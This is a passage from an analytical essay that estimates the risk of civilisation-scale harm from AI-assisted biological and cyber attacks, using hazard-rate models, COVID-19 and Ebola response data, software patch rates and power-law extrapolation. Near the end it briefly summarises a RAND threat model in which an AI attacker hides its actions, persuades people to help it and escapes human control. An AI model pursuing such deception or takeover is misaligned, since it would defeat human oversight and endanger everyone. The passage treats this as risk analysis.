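In the last column, the defender's phase never arrives. If defenders fix half or fewer of the flaws they find, better search tools on both sides help the attacker throughout. The speed of repair may therefore matter more than the quality of the search, particularly for hospitals and small utilities with few technical staff. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which studies organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, also notes that attackers have more flaws available than they have the capacity to exploit. If so, greater capacity would let them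 exploit flaws that now go unused.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a model that is less favourable to defenders than Garfinkel and Dafoe's. Part of the attacker's AI works by eroding what the defender's AI achieves, so the more the defender invests, the more there is to erode. A defender whose investment is initially more effective than the attacker's can lose that advantage as its own spending grows. The models disagree because Garfinkel and Dafoe assume the defender has a finite list of flaws to work through, while *The Adversarial Discount* assumes the attacker can undermine the defence itself.

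Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. Their argument requires that defenders can eventually cover every route of attack, which seems harder in biology if each pathogen needs its own vaccine. Protective equipment and clean indoor air are better candidates for such broad coverage, since they work against many airborne diseases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study that found that biosecurity currently favours attackers, and says that AI may increase this advantage. It also warns that tools built for defence can speed up attacks, so investment in defensive AI may not lower q by more than it raises N or s.

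### The race between attack and defence

If the number of capable actors keeps growing while the response keeps improving, the long-run risk depends on which changes faster. Let N grow at a continuous rate g per year and q fall at a rate h, with r and s constant. After t years the hazard rate is its starting value multiplied by exp((g − h)t). Adding this up over all future time gives the expected number of civilisation-scale attacks:

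starting hazard rate / (h − g), if h is greater than g

If h is equal to g or smaller, the total grows without limit and a catastrophe eventually becomes practically certain.

If the hazard rate starts at 0.0001 a year, the invented figure used earlier, and N grows at 10% a year while q falls at 15%, the hazard shrinks by 5% a year. The expected number of catastrophes over all time is then 0.0001/0.05, or 0.002, so the chance that one ever happens is about 0.2%. If N grows at 15% and q falls at 10%, the hazard grows by 5% a year.

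| | Within 25 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| N grows at 10%, q falls at 15% | 0.14% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Both change at 10% | 0.25% | 1% | practically certain |
| N grows at 15%, q falls at 10% | 0.5% | 26% | practically certain |

Over 25 years, the best and worst cases differ by a factor of about three and a half, but over all time the best case is survival and the worst is ruin. Nobody can measure g or h to within five percentage points, so the formula is much more useful for estimating risk over the next few decades than over the distant future.

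The rates cannot stay constant forever either. N cannot exceed the number of people alive, and once it levels off, any steady fall in q keeps the total finite. But q may have a floor, because some flaw in the response may be impossible to remove. In that case, the hazard rate never falls to zero and the total again grows without limit, however slowly.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) study the same condition for extinction and comparably permanent disasters. Civilisation can survive indefinitely only if cumulative risk, the sum of the hazard rate over all time, is finite, so the hazard rate must fall fast enough to keep the sum finite. In one of their examples, speeding up technological progress while safety improves at a fixed pace makes the sum infinite, even though the hazard rate can still fall every year.

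Trammell and Aschenbrenner nevertheless argue that speeding up technology as a whole usually lowers long-run risk, since it shortens the time spent in each dangerous state. The formula above gives the same result when defence is winning. Doubling both g and h, to 20% and 30%, halves the total from 0.002 to 0.001. But doubling g alone, to 20% against an h of 15%, makes a catastrophe practically certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the basic argument applies only to a balanced acceleration. They add that a richer society will want to spend more on safety, which makes such a balance more likely if governments choose policy well. Balance is a demanding condition for the next few years, when AI could raise N faster than governments can build hospitals or replace old software.

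A plausible middle case is that attackers pull ahead for a while and defenders then catch up. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.0001 per year, grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year for ten years and then shrinks at the same rate. It peaks at 0.002, and the expected number of catastrophes over all time is 0.013, about half of it before the peak. If the turning point comes after five years, the total falls by four-fifths, to 0.0027.

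## Finding evidence on how well societies respond

How much defences can improve depends on how good they are now, and most of the evidence on how well they currently work comes from emergencies that nobody caused on purpose. Anyone estimating the risk has to use evidence from natural epidemics and limited cyberattacks, then judge how much of it applies to an attacker using AI.

### The spread in COVID-19 deaths

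COVID-19 is the nearest thing to an experiment on how well societies respond, because almost every country faced the same new virus within a few months. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* puts excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond what past trends predicted, at 5.9 million in 2020 and 10.0 million in 2021. Bulgaria had the highest rate, at about 521 excess deaths per 100,000 people a year, or roughly 1% of its population over the two years. Seven countries and territories, including Japan, Mongolia and New Zealand, had fewer deaths than expected. The excess death rate across eastern and central Europe and central Asia was eleven times the rate across east Asia, southeast Asia and Oceania.

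Age and geography, rather than the response, explain some of that gap. The virus mostly killed old people, and some countries have many more of them. Six of the seven places with fewer deaths than expected are islands, which can close their borders more easily. The counts are also uncertain. An earlier analysis, *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated 18.2 million excess deaths for the same two years and ranked Bolivia first instead of Bulgaria.

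If the death rate worldwide had matched Bulgaria's, about 80 million people would have died, a tenth of the threshold. COVID-19 shows that the same virus can lead to very different outcomes in different countries, but even the worst national outcome was far milder than the failure that q measures.

### Preparedness scores as evidence for q

In October 2019, weeks before the COVID-19 pandemic began, NTI and its partners published the Global Health Security Index, which scores 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second. The scores would be an easy way to estimate response quality if they had predicted which countries would do well in the pandemic.

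Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among the larger European Union countries and the UK, higher scores on the index at first went with higher death rates (a correlation of +0.52), the opposite of what would be expected. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it had reversed to −0.55. An estimator could therefore have reached three different conclusions about the index, depending on when they checked it.

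Better-prepared countries count their dead more completely, which makes their death tolls look worse by comparison. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* adjusts for this and for age. After these adjustments, each 10% increase in the preparedness index is associated with about 10% fewer COVID-19 deaths in the first 300 days, though the uncertainty interval for that estimate just reaches zero.

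Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*, made similar corrections for 183 countries. Adjusting for age changed the correlation between score and excess deaths from +0.11 to −0.39. They did not find this result when they used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or *The Economist*. Their main analysis used the 2021 edition of the index, with the 2019 edition only as a check. Some of the researchers work for NTI. By contrast, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, which used the 2019 edition among other measures, found no meaningful link in 177 countries between preparedness and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust in government and in other people predicted low infection rates better.

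Even at face value, a correlation of −0.39 is weak. It accounts for 15% of the variation in death rates between countries (0.39 squared), so knowing a country's score narrows the uncertainty about its death rate by only 8%. In Ledesma and colleagues' analysis, the part of the index with the strongest correlation was government effectiveness (−0.60), which has no special connection with disease. The score for emergency response operations had almost no correlation (−0.03). *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 countries and finds that the link with the overall score weakens when rich countries and emerging economies are analysed separately. The index seems to work largely as a rough measure of how wealthy and well run a country is.

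More fundamentally, such scores are weak evidence for q because they rank countries against one another, while q is about whether the whole world's response fails. Countries rely on the same vaccine factories and the same few makers of protective equipment, so a shortage can hit countries with high and low scores at the same time. When estimating q, data from 183 countries facing one virus should therefore count as closer to one observation than to 183.

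### Four outbreaks of one virus

Ebola has tested societies' responses more than once. The Bundibugyo type of the virus, which has no licensed vaccine or treatment, has caused the outbreaks below. The two in 2026 are linked, because most of Uganda's patients caught the disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

| Outbreak | Laboratory-confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Uganda, 2007 | 56 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo, 2012 | 36 |
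| Uganda, 2026 | 20 (by 8 July) |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo, 2026 | 12,550 (by 2 December) |

The median is 46 cases and the mean is about 3,200. Someone who had judged the response in 2025 from the two earlier outbreaks would have expected a few dozen cases and been wrong by a factor of more than 250.

The Congolese outbreak began in February, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026), but officials did not declare it until 15 May. Health workers mistook some early cases for malaria or typhoid, and laboratories tested for the more common type of Ebola. WHO reported that the disease had spread from one health zone to 49 by the end of July. In August, 60% to 70% of new patients were people contact tracers had not been following.

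WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 6,209 deaths by 2 December. Health workers have followed up 79% to 84% of known contacts each week, against a target of 95%. Confirmed cases have risen by an average of about 73 a day since early August. This is much slower than uncontrolled doubling, but the outbreak is still far from contained more than six months after the declaration.

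Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026) describe warning signals that BEACON, an open-access surveillance programme, reported from the region in the weeks before the declaration. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) calls undetected spread on this scale "a collective failure of global health security", but judges the early response prompt once it began. A single grade would hide this difference between detection and response.

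Uganda did much better against the same virus. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) traces Uganda's first case to someone who crossed the border on 8 May. The health system recorded the event on 14 May, after a community leader raised the alarm, and finished its early response actions on 16 May. Only five of the 20 patients caught the disease inside Uganda. Many of the reviewers work for Uganda's health ministry, so they were partly assessing their own work, but the low case count supports their findings. They credit almost twenty years of practice responding to similar viruses, and informal advance notice from Congo also helped.

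Most countries respond more slowly. Kayiwa and colleagues cite a study that measured the response to 41 public health events in five countries against three targets. Of these events, 54% were detected within seven days, 71% were reported to the authorities within a day, and 49% had a completed early response within another seven days, so at most 49% can have met all three targets.

A deliberate attack would probably be harder to contain than these outbreaks. In Congo, the usual tests happened to miss the disease, and an attacker might deliberately choose one that they miss. Ebola spreads through bodily fluids, and an airborne virus that circulated unnoticed for three months would have spread much further. People also don't always cooperate, even when a disease is frightening. About half of Congo's confirmed patients have died, yet some people stay away from clinics out of fear and others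 believe rumours that Ebola isn't real. The pattern of cases might help defenders, though. In NTI's fictional attack, cases appeared in several cities at once, which immediately made investigators suspicious.

### Vaccines and the 2025 exercise

British regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine backed by results from a large trial on 2 December 2020, 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. CEPI, an international body that funds vaccine development, wants to cut that time to 100 days. CEPI's *New models of health-defence collaboration* cites modelling in which having COVID-19 vaccines within 100 days might have saved more than eight million lives.

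The response to Bundibugyo has been much slower than that target. According to WHO, Congo asked in August for doses of Ervebo, a stockpiled vaccine against the more common type of Ebola that may partly protect against Bundibugyo. WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026) reports that on 4 November expert groups recommended testing the first two vaccines designed for Bundibugyo in the outbreak. That was 173 days after the declaration, and the vaccines had not yet joined the trial, though scientists had known of the virus since 2007. Speed evidently depends on whether anyone has paid for the early work before the emergency, as governments and companies had for coronaviruses. A pandemic that threatened rich countries would attract money at once, but the money couldn't make up for years of missing research on an unfamiliar pathogen.

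NTI assumed that an effective vaccine would take longer to arrive than the COVID-19 vaccine did. Its scenario opens on 15 July 2026 with 54,712 cases in 13 countries, and an effective vaccine starts being distributed 13 months later, on 14 August 2027, even though AI speeds up the research. By then about a tenth of humanity has caught the disease. The scenario therefore assumes that other measures, or luck, keep the other nine-tenths from catching it for over a year. These figures come from a model that NTI commissioned for a discussion. They are useful as one informed judgement of how such a response might go, but they aren't evidence that it would go that way.

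Many companies that make synthetic DNA screen their customers and the sequences they order, following voluntary standards. Participants in the exercise feared that attackers would use AI to get round these checks, and noted that many legitimate suppliers can't afford to detect such attempts. The fictional attackers simply posed as a biotechnology startup. Better screening stops some attacks before they begin, so it lowers N or s rather than q, and GovAI's count of capable actors already allows for it.

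### Patching, spread and recovery in cyberspace

The best historical case of a fast-spreading cyberattack is NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military intelligence aimed at Ukraine in June 2017. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) describes how it brought down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds and spread to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion, about 0.01% of annual world output.

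No human team can contain something that moves at that speed, so the outcome depended mostly on recovery. The shipping company Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. Meanwhile, staff did much of the work by hand, and the company's chairman later said that volume had fallen by only 20%. Maersk was also lucky, because a power cut in Ghana had taken one machine offline, and that machine held the only surviving copy of the data that controlled access to the company's network. Maersk could also buy new computers and fly people between offices because other companies' systems still worked. An attack that stopped power and payments in many countries would remove that outside help, so ten days is closer to a best case than to an average.

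Defenders found far more security flaws in 2026 than before. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but because the total has doubled, twice as many flaws are being exploited. The 1.4% figure also excludes attacks that nobody has noticed.

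Software maintainers fix flaws more slowly than AI finds them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports a count by VulnCheck of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of those its AI had found. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, a fix rate of about 4%. The true rate is probably higher, since some reports are recent and maintainers may not have marked every repair. But it would have to exceed half before better search tools could favour the defender in the simple model of the previous section.

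Large companies can keep up better. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program doesn't have that many staff, and attackers can target that program instead.

That same month, PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, needed emergency fixes. Researchers using OpenAI and Google models had found two critical flaws in it, and The Next Web reported that PHP's developers released the fixes on 21 October. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys,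 but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation.

The PHP case is modest evidence in favour of the defenders. They found the flaws first, and large institutions accepted some disruption to protect themselves. It is little help in judging what would happen if attackers found a flaw first and no fix was ready. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours to take over AISI's test network, so even a patch released within days could come too late.

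In November a string of outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies saw no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages, so the outages shouldn't count as attacks in an estimate of r or s. The security agency's outage is still relevant to how much harm a hurried defence can do, because the US director of national intelligence blamed it on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

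### Whether AI strengthens the defenders

The optimistic case is that defenders have the same models as attackers, plus more money, legal access to data and no need to hide. One participant in NTI's exercise argued that AI would help non-state groups most in attack and states most in defence, through better disease surveillance, quicker identification of pathogens and faster vaccines. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) lists similar benefits, including faster and more confident diagnosis. If an AI system had prompted a doctor in Congo to consider Ebola in March, it might have saved two months.

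But the doctor would still have needed the right test. Much of what has slowed the response in Congo is physical or political: unpaved roads, shortages of protective equipment, strikes by unpaid health workers, and threats from rebel groups. Better models will not remove those obstacles soon.

Vaccines have the same problem. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genome was published, and American regulators authorised it 340 days after that, so instant design by AI would have saved only two days. AI could plausibly save more time by picking candidates that are less likely to fail in trials, or by helping to plan trials and factories. But people would still have to enrol volunteers, wait to see who falls ill, and make and deliver billions of doses.

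Software has fewer physical limits, so AI should help defenders more there, particularly if models can write and test repairs as well as find flaws. But a hospital still has to install the repair without breaking its equipment. I expect AI to improve the typical response considerably and the worst responses much less. Since q depends mainly on the worst responses, it may fall less than we would expect from progress at the best-run organisations.

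### From the evidence to a range

The available inputs differ greatly in quality, and it helps to write down which ones somebody has measured.

| Input | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect an outbreak | 54% of 41 events within 7 days; about 90 days in Congo in 2026 | measured, for natural outbreaks |
| Time to a vaccine | 326 days for COVID-19; none yet for Bundibugyo | measured, in very few cases |
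| Share of reported software flaws fixed | about 4% in one ledger | measured, but incomplete |
| Time to rebuild one large company's systems | 10 days at Maersk | measured once |
| How often detection takes longer than three months | a few known cases | judged |
| How much harder a deliberate attack is to handle | exercises and argument | judged |
| How much AI shortens each delay | hardly any field data | judged |

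Detection time is one example of how to turn such inputs into a range. If we assume that its logarithm follows a bell curve, the 54% of events detected within seven days fixes one point on the curve. A second point requires a judgement about the slow cases, for instance that 5% of outbreaks go undetected for more than 90 days. Detection time then has a median of 6 days, a mean of 23 days and a 90% range from less than a day to 90 days.

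If the share of outbreaks that take more than 90 days to detect is judged to be 10% rather than 5%, the median delay hardly changes but the mean more than doubles, to 58 days. The measured figure is the same in both cases, and there are too few records of very late detection to tell which share is right. The true share may be higher than the records suggest, because they leave out outbreaks that nobody ever detects.

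The estimator must then adjust for a deliberate attack. Suppose that detection could take anywhere from half as long to twice as long as in a natural outbreak, with neither direction more likely. Under the 5% judgement, this extra uncertainty raises the top of the range only from 90 days to 98, because the range was already wide. But if attackers can reliably double the delay, the median becomes 12 days and the top of the range 180. The direction and size of the adjustment therefore matter more than widening the range slightly for safety.

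The same method works for the time it takes to get a vaccine or restore essential services, but the data there cover only one or two cases, so nearly the whole curve is judgement. An estimator should also avoid drawing these delays independently. A government that detects an outbreak late because it is poor or at war will probably also contain it slowly, as Congo's has, so the worst combinations are more common than independent draws would imply.

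## Estimating the step from a large attack to a civilisation-scale one

Most published estimates concern events that kill far fewer than 800 million people. Researchers have good reasons to focus on these smaller events, since comparable ones have happened before and forecasters can picture them in some detail. But anyone who starts from these estimates also has to estimate the chance that an event that reaches the lower threshold goes on to kill 800 million.

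### Extrapolating along a heavy tail

The usual method assumes that death tolls follow a power law, in which the chance that an event kills more than x people is proportional to x^(−α). If α is 1, events ten times as deadly are ten times as rare. If α is 0.5, they are only about three times as rare. Of the events that kill more than a million people, the share that kill more than 800 million is

800^(−α)

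| α | Share of events above 1 million deaths that exceed 800 million | Share of expected deaths that come from those largest events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 85% |
| 0.71 | 0.9% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.13% | 33% |
| 1.4 | 0.009% | 5% |

The last column covers only events above a million deaths and caps each death toll at 8 billion. A small α means a heavy tail, in which rare, enormous events account for much of the total harm. Events the size of NTI's fictional pandemic (60 million deaths) can make up most of the expected harm only if α is above about 0.86.

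Experts in the survey on language models and biological risk put the annual risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 1.5%. The civilisation-scale threshold is 8,000 times that death toll. With α at 0.5, the annual risk of crossing it would be about 1 in 6,000, and with α at 1, about 1 in 530,000. The choice of α matters far more than the choice between 1.5% and the same experts' baseline of 0.3%, which differ by only a factor of five.

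The table also gives part of q, the chance that a large attack crosses the threshold. If one in ten large attacks kills a million people, q is 0.35% when α is 0.5 and 0.013% when α is 1.

### What the historical records support

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, collected 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with death tolls for 182 of them. They left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended. They calculated each epidemic's intensity, the number of deaths per year as a share of the world's population. Intensities followed a single curve across almost four orders of magnitude, with a power-law tail with an exponent of 0.71.

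The most intense epidemic in the record was the 1918 influenza, which killed 5.7 people per thousand per year. At the recent rate of new epidemics, Marani and colleagues expect one at least that intense every 400 years on average. An epidemic that killed 10% of humanity in one year would be about 18 times as intense. Extending the curve to that intensity gives one such epidemic every 3,000 years, or one every 1,900 years if the deaths were spread over two years. The exponent of 0.71 describes intensity, so using it in the formula for total deaths is only a rough approximation.

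Older history provides a partial check on the extrapolated rate. The plague of Justinian, in the sixth century, is thought to have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and the Black Death may have killed 10%. Two such events in fifteen centuries make the rate plausible to within a factor of a few, although both plagues lasted for years and struck people without modern medicine. History provides no similar check for much larger pandemics. In an earlier conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity should occur at least once every 12,000 years on average, but they left this figure out of the published paper.

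For terrorism, Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used data on 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 to estimate how likely an attack as deadly as September 11 was, given all the others. A power law gave a 30% or 35% chance of at least one such attack in the period, depending on where the tail began. The stretched exponential and lognormal distributions, which eventually fall faster, gave 19% and 11%. All three fitted the data about equally well.

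The estimates differ by only a factor of three because September 11 killed about six times as many people as the next-deadliest attack. The civilisation-scale threshold of 800 million deaths, however, is almost 300,000 times the New York toll of 2,749. Clauset and Woodard report a power-law exponent of 2.4 for the probability density, so the exponent for the chance of exceeding a given toll is 1.4. With that exponent, about one in 45 million attacks at least as deadly as September 11 would kill 800 million people or more. For international attacks alone, the exponent is 0.93 and the proportion is one in 120,000.

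Neither number is very reliable. Most of the attacks in the database involved conventional weapons such as guns and explosives, and no bombing could kill 800 million people. Paddock (2013) notes in *Editorial* that statisticians who discussed the paper questioned how best to model extreme events and whether attacks are independent draws from one distribution. Clauset and Woodard themselves say it would be foolish to believe that assumption in a strong sense or over very long periods.

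Even when a power law fits the data well, α can change far out in the tail. Suppose α is 0.5 up to 10 million deaths and 1 beyond that. Of the events that kill at least a million people, 0.4% would then kill more than 800 million, compared with 3.5% if α stayed at 0.5. There are too few events above 10 million deaths to detect the change. The tail must steepen somewhere, because if α were 0.5 throughout, about 1% of million-death events would kill more people than are alive.

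Past death tolls already reflect whatever people did to limit the harm. If an estimator uses those tolls to work out the share of large attacks that reach civilisation scale, multiplying that share by a separate chance that the response fails would count the response twice.

### Why a deliberate attack might have a thinner or a fatter tail

People change their behaviour when a disease frightens them, which makes the largest death tolls less likely. Marani and colleagues cite modelling that suggests COVID-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries if it had spread unchecked. A deadlier disease would probably provoke stronger precautions, at least where people could afford to stay at home.

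Deliberate biological attacks have also killed far fewer people than natural outbreaks. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) describes a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone. Another 24 biological crimes killed one person in total. States have done more damage. During the Second World War, one Japanese attack in China caused an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people, but the threshold for a civilisation-scale catastrophe is about 27,000 times higher.

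The tail may be fatter than these records suggest because they describe natural diseases and mostly clumsy attackers. Natural diseases often face a trade-off between deadliness and ability to spread, which a designer might try to avoid. Several releases at once could also overwhelm a response that could handle one. Single populations have suffered losses far above 10%. When European diseases reached North America, the Massachusett lost 86% of their people and the Western Abenaki lost 98%. These populations had no immunity and often faced several diseases together. It is unknown whether anyone could cause similar losses in a world of 8 billion people with modern medicine.

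An estimator can give weight to both arguments. A 10% chance that α is 0.5 and a 90% chance that it is 1.4 gives an average share of 0.36%, nearly all of it from the 0.5 case. The average therefore depends much more on the weight given to a fat tail than on the exact exponent of the thin one. That weight is a judgement, as is the allowance for an uncertain response. Willis and colleagues found little evidence for assessing the risk of a deliberately engineered pandemic.

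### Three routes to a figure for extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three methods to estimate the chance that biological weapons or research cause human extinction, and treated the results as order-of-magnitude guesses. The first method was an informal survey at a 2008 conference, where the median participant gave an engineered pandemic a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100.

The second way started from a risk assessment of research on viruses that could cause pandemics, which put the annual chance that an accident in the United States starts a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover research in other countries, which gives 0.016% to 0.8%. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction or permanent collapse, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

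The third method used a power law. For biological and chemical terrorism they set α at 0.5, so the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is 5 billion^(−0.5), or 0.0014%. They assumed one attack per year and a 10% chance that so many deaths would eventually lead to extinction. For war they set α at 0.41 and assumed that a new war starts every two years and that biological weapons cause a tenth of the very largest death tolls.

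| Method | Annual chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Survey, spread evenly over the years to 2100 | about 1 in 4,600 |
| Research accidents and misuse | 1 in 63 million to 1 in 1.3 million |
| Power law, terrorism | about 1 in 700,000 |
| Power law, war | about 1 in 2 million |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of more than 10,000, and each depends on at least one guessed number. The terrorism calculation is also flawed because its formula applies only to attacks that kill at least one person, while most of the incidents behind its rate of one per year killed nobody. Counting only the deadly incidents gives about one every 16 years, which lowers the result to roughly 1 in 11 million. Including chemical attacks, which were also used to estimate the exponent, would raise it again.

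Millett and Snyder-Beattie, however, call their models conservative because models built on past data leave out the main source of future risk, technology that lets many more people make advanced weapons. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites a much higher judgement by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the coming century.

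These are all estimates of extinction, so they can only set a minimum for the chance of losing 10% of humanity. If we change only the death toll in the terrorism model, which assumes one attack a year, the annual chance of an attack that kills 800 million people is about 1 in 28,000. That is 25 times the model's figure for extinction.

### Collapse and extinction

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, separate the stages more clearly. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets humanity survive and recover even if it does. The chance of extinction is

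p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that a threat gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past the response, and e the chance that it finally gets past resilience.

In the four-factor formula, N × r × s corresponds to c, and q is close to g. An estimate of civilisation-scale risk should leave out the last factor, e, although recovery still matters for deciding whether an institutional breakdown is lasting. If c is 10% over some period, g is 1% and e is 1%, the chance of a global catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of extinction is 1 in 100,000, so confusing the two gives an answer that is wrong by a factor of 100.

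Halving any one layer's failure probability halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which would be easiest to halve. They usually favour spending on all three layers, because the cheapest improvements to each run out. Their formula leaves out interactions between layers. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment.

RAND's 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examines what would have to be true for e to be high. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, lead researcher Michael Vermeer explains that the team hypothesised that no describable scenario makes AI a conclusive extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The team judged that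 pathogens could plausibly cause extinction, but only if the attacker also reached the communities that would isolate themselves.

The study imagined an AI system as the attacker and found that it would need four things:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without human support after society began to collapse.

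People who use AI as a tool would struggle most with the last of these, because they would depend on the society they were destroying and their own weapon might kill them. A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a critical reply, objects that an AI which had already taken control of humanity would have unlimited time to cause human extinction. That objection concerns loss of control rather than attacks by people.

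Killing a tenth of humanity requires much less than causing extinction. The attacker does not have to want extinction, reach isolated communities or do anything after the first months. Evidence that extinction is very hard to cause is therefore only weak evidence that q is low.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call it an open question how often collapse would lead to extinction. Survivors might rebuild, or they might never recover and die out in a later disaster that an advanced society could have prevented. Collapse can also begin well before a disease has killed a tenth of humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a "wildfire" scenario in which a pandemic disrupts food, water, power and law enforcement. A biological attack could therefore cross the institutional half of the threshold with fewer than 800 million direct deaths.

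### How a cyberattack could reach the threshold

Cyberattacks need a separate estimate because there is no record of mass deaths from them to fit a curve to. The harm would have to pass from computers to electricity, and from there to water, food, payments and hospitals. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of 152 documents on resilience to global catastrophes, describes part of this chain. A long blackout would stop food storage and transport, cut off cities that depend on constant deliveries, and eventually reduce harvests as fertiliser ran out.

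A small initial failure can cause large losses. *Network resilience* (2020) reports that the North American blackout of 2003 began with one tripped power line and caused losses of about $10 billion, similar to those from NotPetya. Power returned within about two days, so most households and shops could rely on supplies they already had. *Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (2022) modelled a cyberattack during a heatwave in New York State. In its worst case, the state lost $120 million, or 2.7% of one day's output. The study presents this as a lower bound, but even a loss a hundred times larger would be less than three days of the state's output.

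Duration therefore matters more than the initial damage. *Talking After Lights Out* (2021) explains that a restart could be slow because the grid needs a communications network to coordinate its recovery, and that network needs power from the grid. A full restart after a cyberattack might take days or weeks, and attackers still inside the system could sabotage the restart.

Suppose each attempt to restore power takes ten days and the attackers spoil half of them. Power stays off for more than 90 days only if the first nine attempts fail, which has a 0.2% chance. If the attackers spoil 80% of attempts, the chance rises to 13%, even though the first day of the attack could look the same in both cases.

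Operators can sometimes avoid the problem. After Russian attacks disrupted the digital controls of Ukraine's grid, its operators ran it by hand. Jehn and colleagues warn that more modern grids are less likely to have this option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest the simpler precaution of not storing the plan for a power cut on a computer.

Losses can also grow faster than the damage that causes them. Jehn and colleagues cite Japan in the Second World War, where the destruction of about 30% of industrial capacity cut production by about 80%. Japan later rebuilt its economy with a great deal of outside help, so even that collapse in production did not become a lasting breakdown.

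There is very little evidence on this whole chain. Jehn and colleagues' review has a single paragraph on cyberattacks, with two references, partly because its database search terms did not include them. Research on extreme disasters often studies one system at a time. For example, *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines whether the United States could feed itself without farming or trade, but assumes that its infrastructure still works. A severe cyberattack would leave crops in the fields but disable the systems that harvest, process and deliver them. Estimating q for such an attack requires judging how long essential services might stay down and how long a large society could hold together without them, and no past cyberattack has come close to showing either.

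## Combining the parts into one estimate

The fullest published attempt to multiply these factors together is GovAI's model of lone attackers, which Luca Righetti built. Earlier sections have used most of its inputs separately. The whole model is a product of six factors:

people × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × escalation × deaths

The first three factors multiply to give N, the number of capable actors. Operational success is the share of people with the laboratory skill who would also get past practical obstacles, such as suppliers' checks and the police. The attempt rate is r. Escalation, which corresponds to s, is the chance that an attack causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The last factor, the number of deaths in such an epidemic, takes the place of q in the four-factor formula.

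### Rebuilding the model

Where the table gives two values, the first is for today and the second is for the scenario in which AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make a known virus. The last two rows are the products.

| | PhDs in laboratory biology | Science graduates | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | about 220 million |
| Laboratory success | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% | |
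| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% | |
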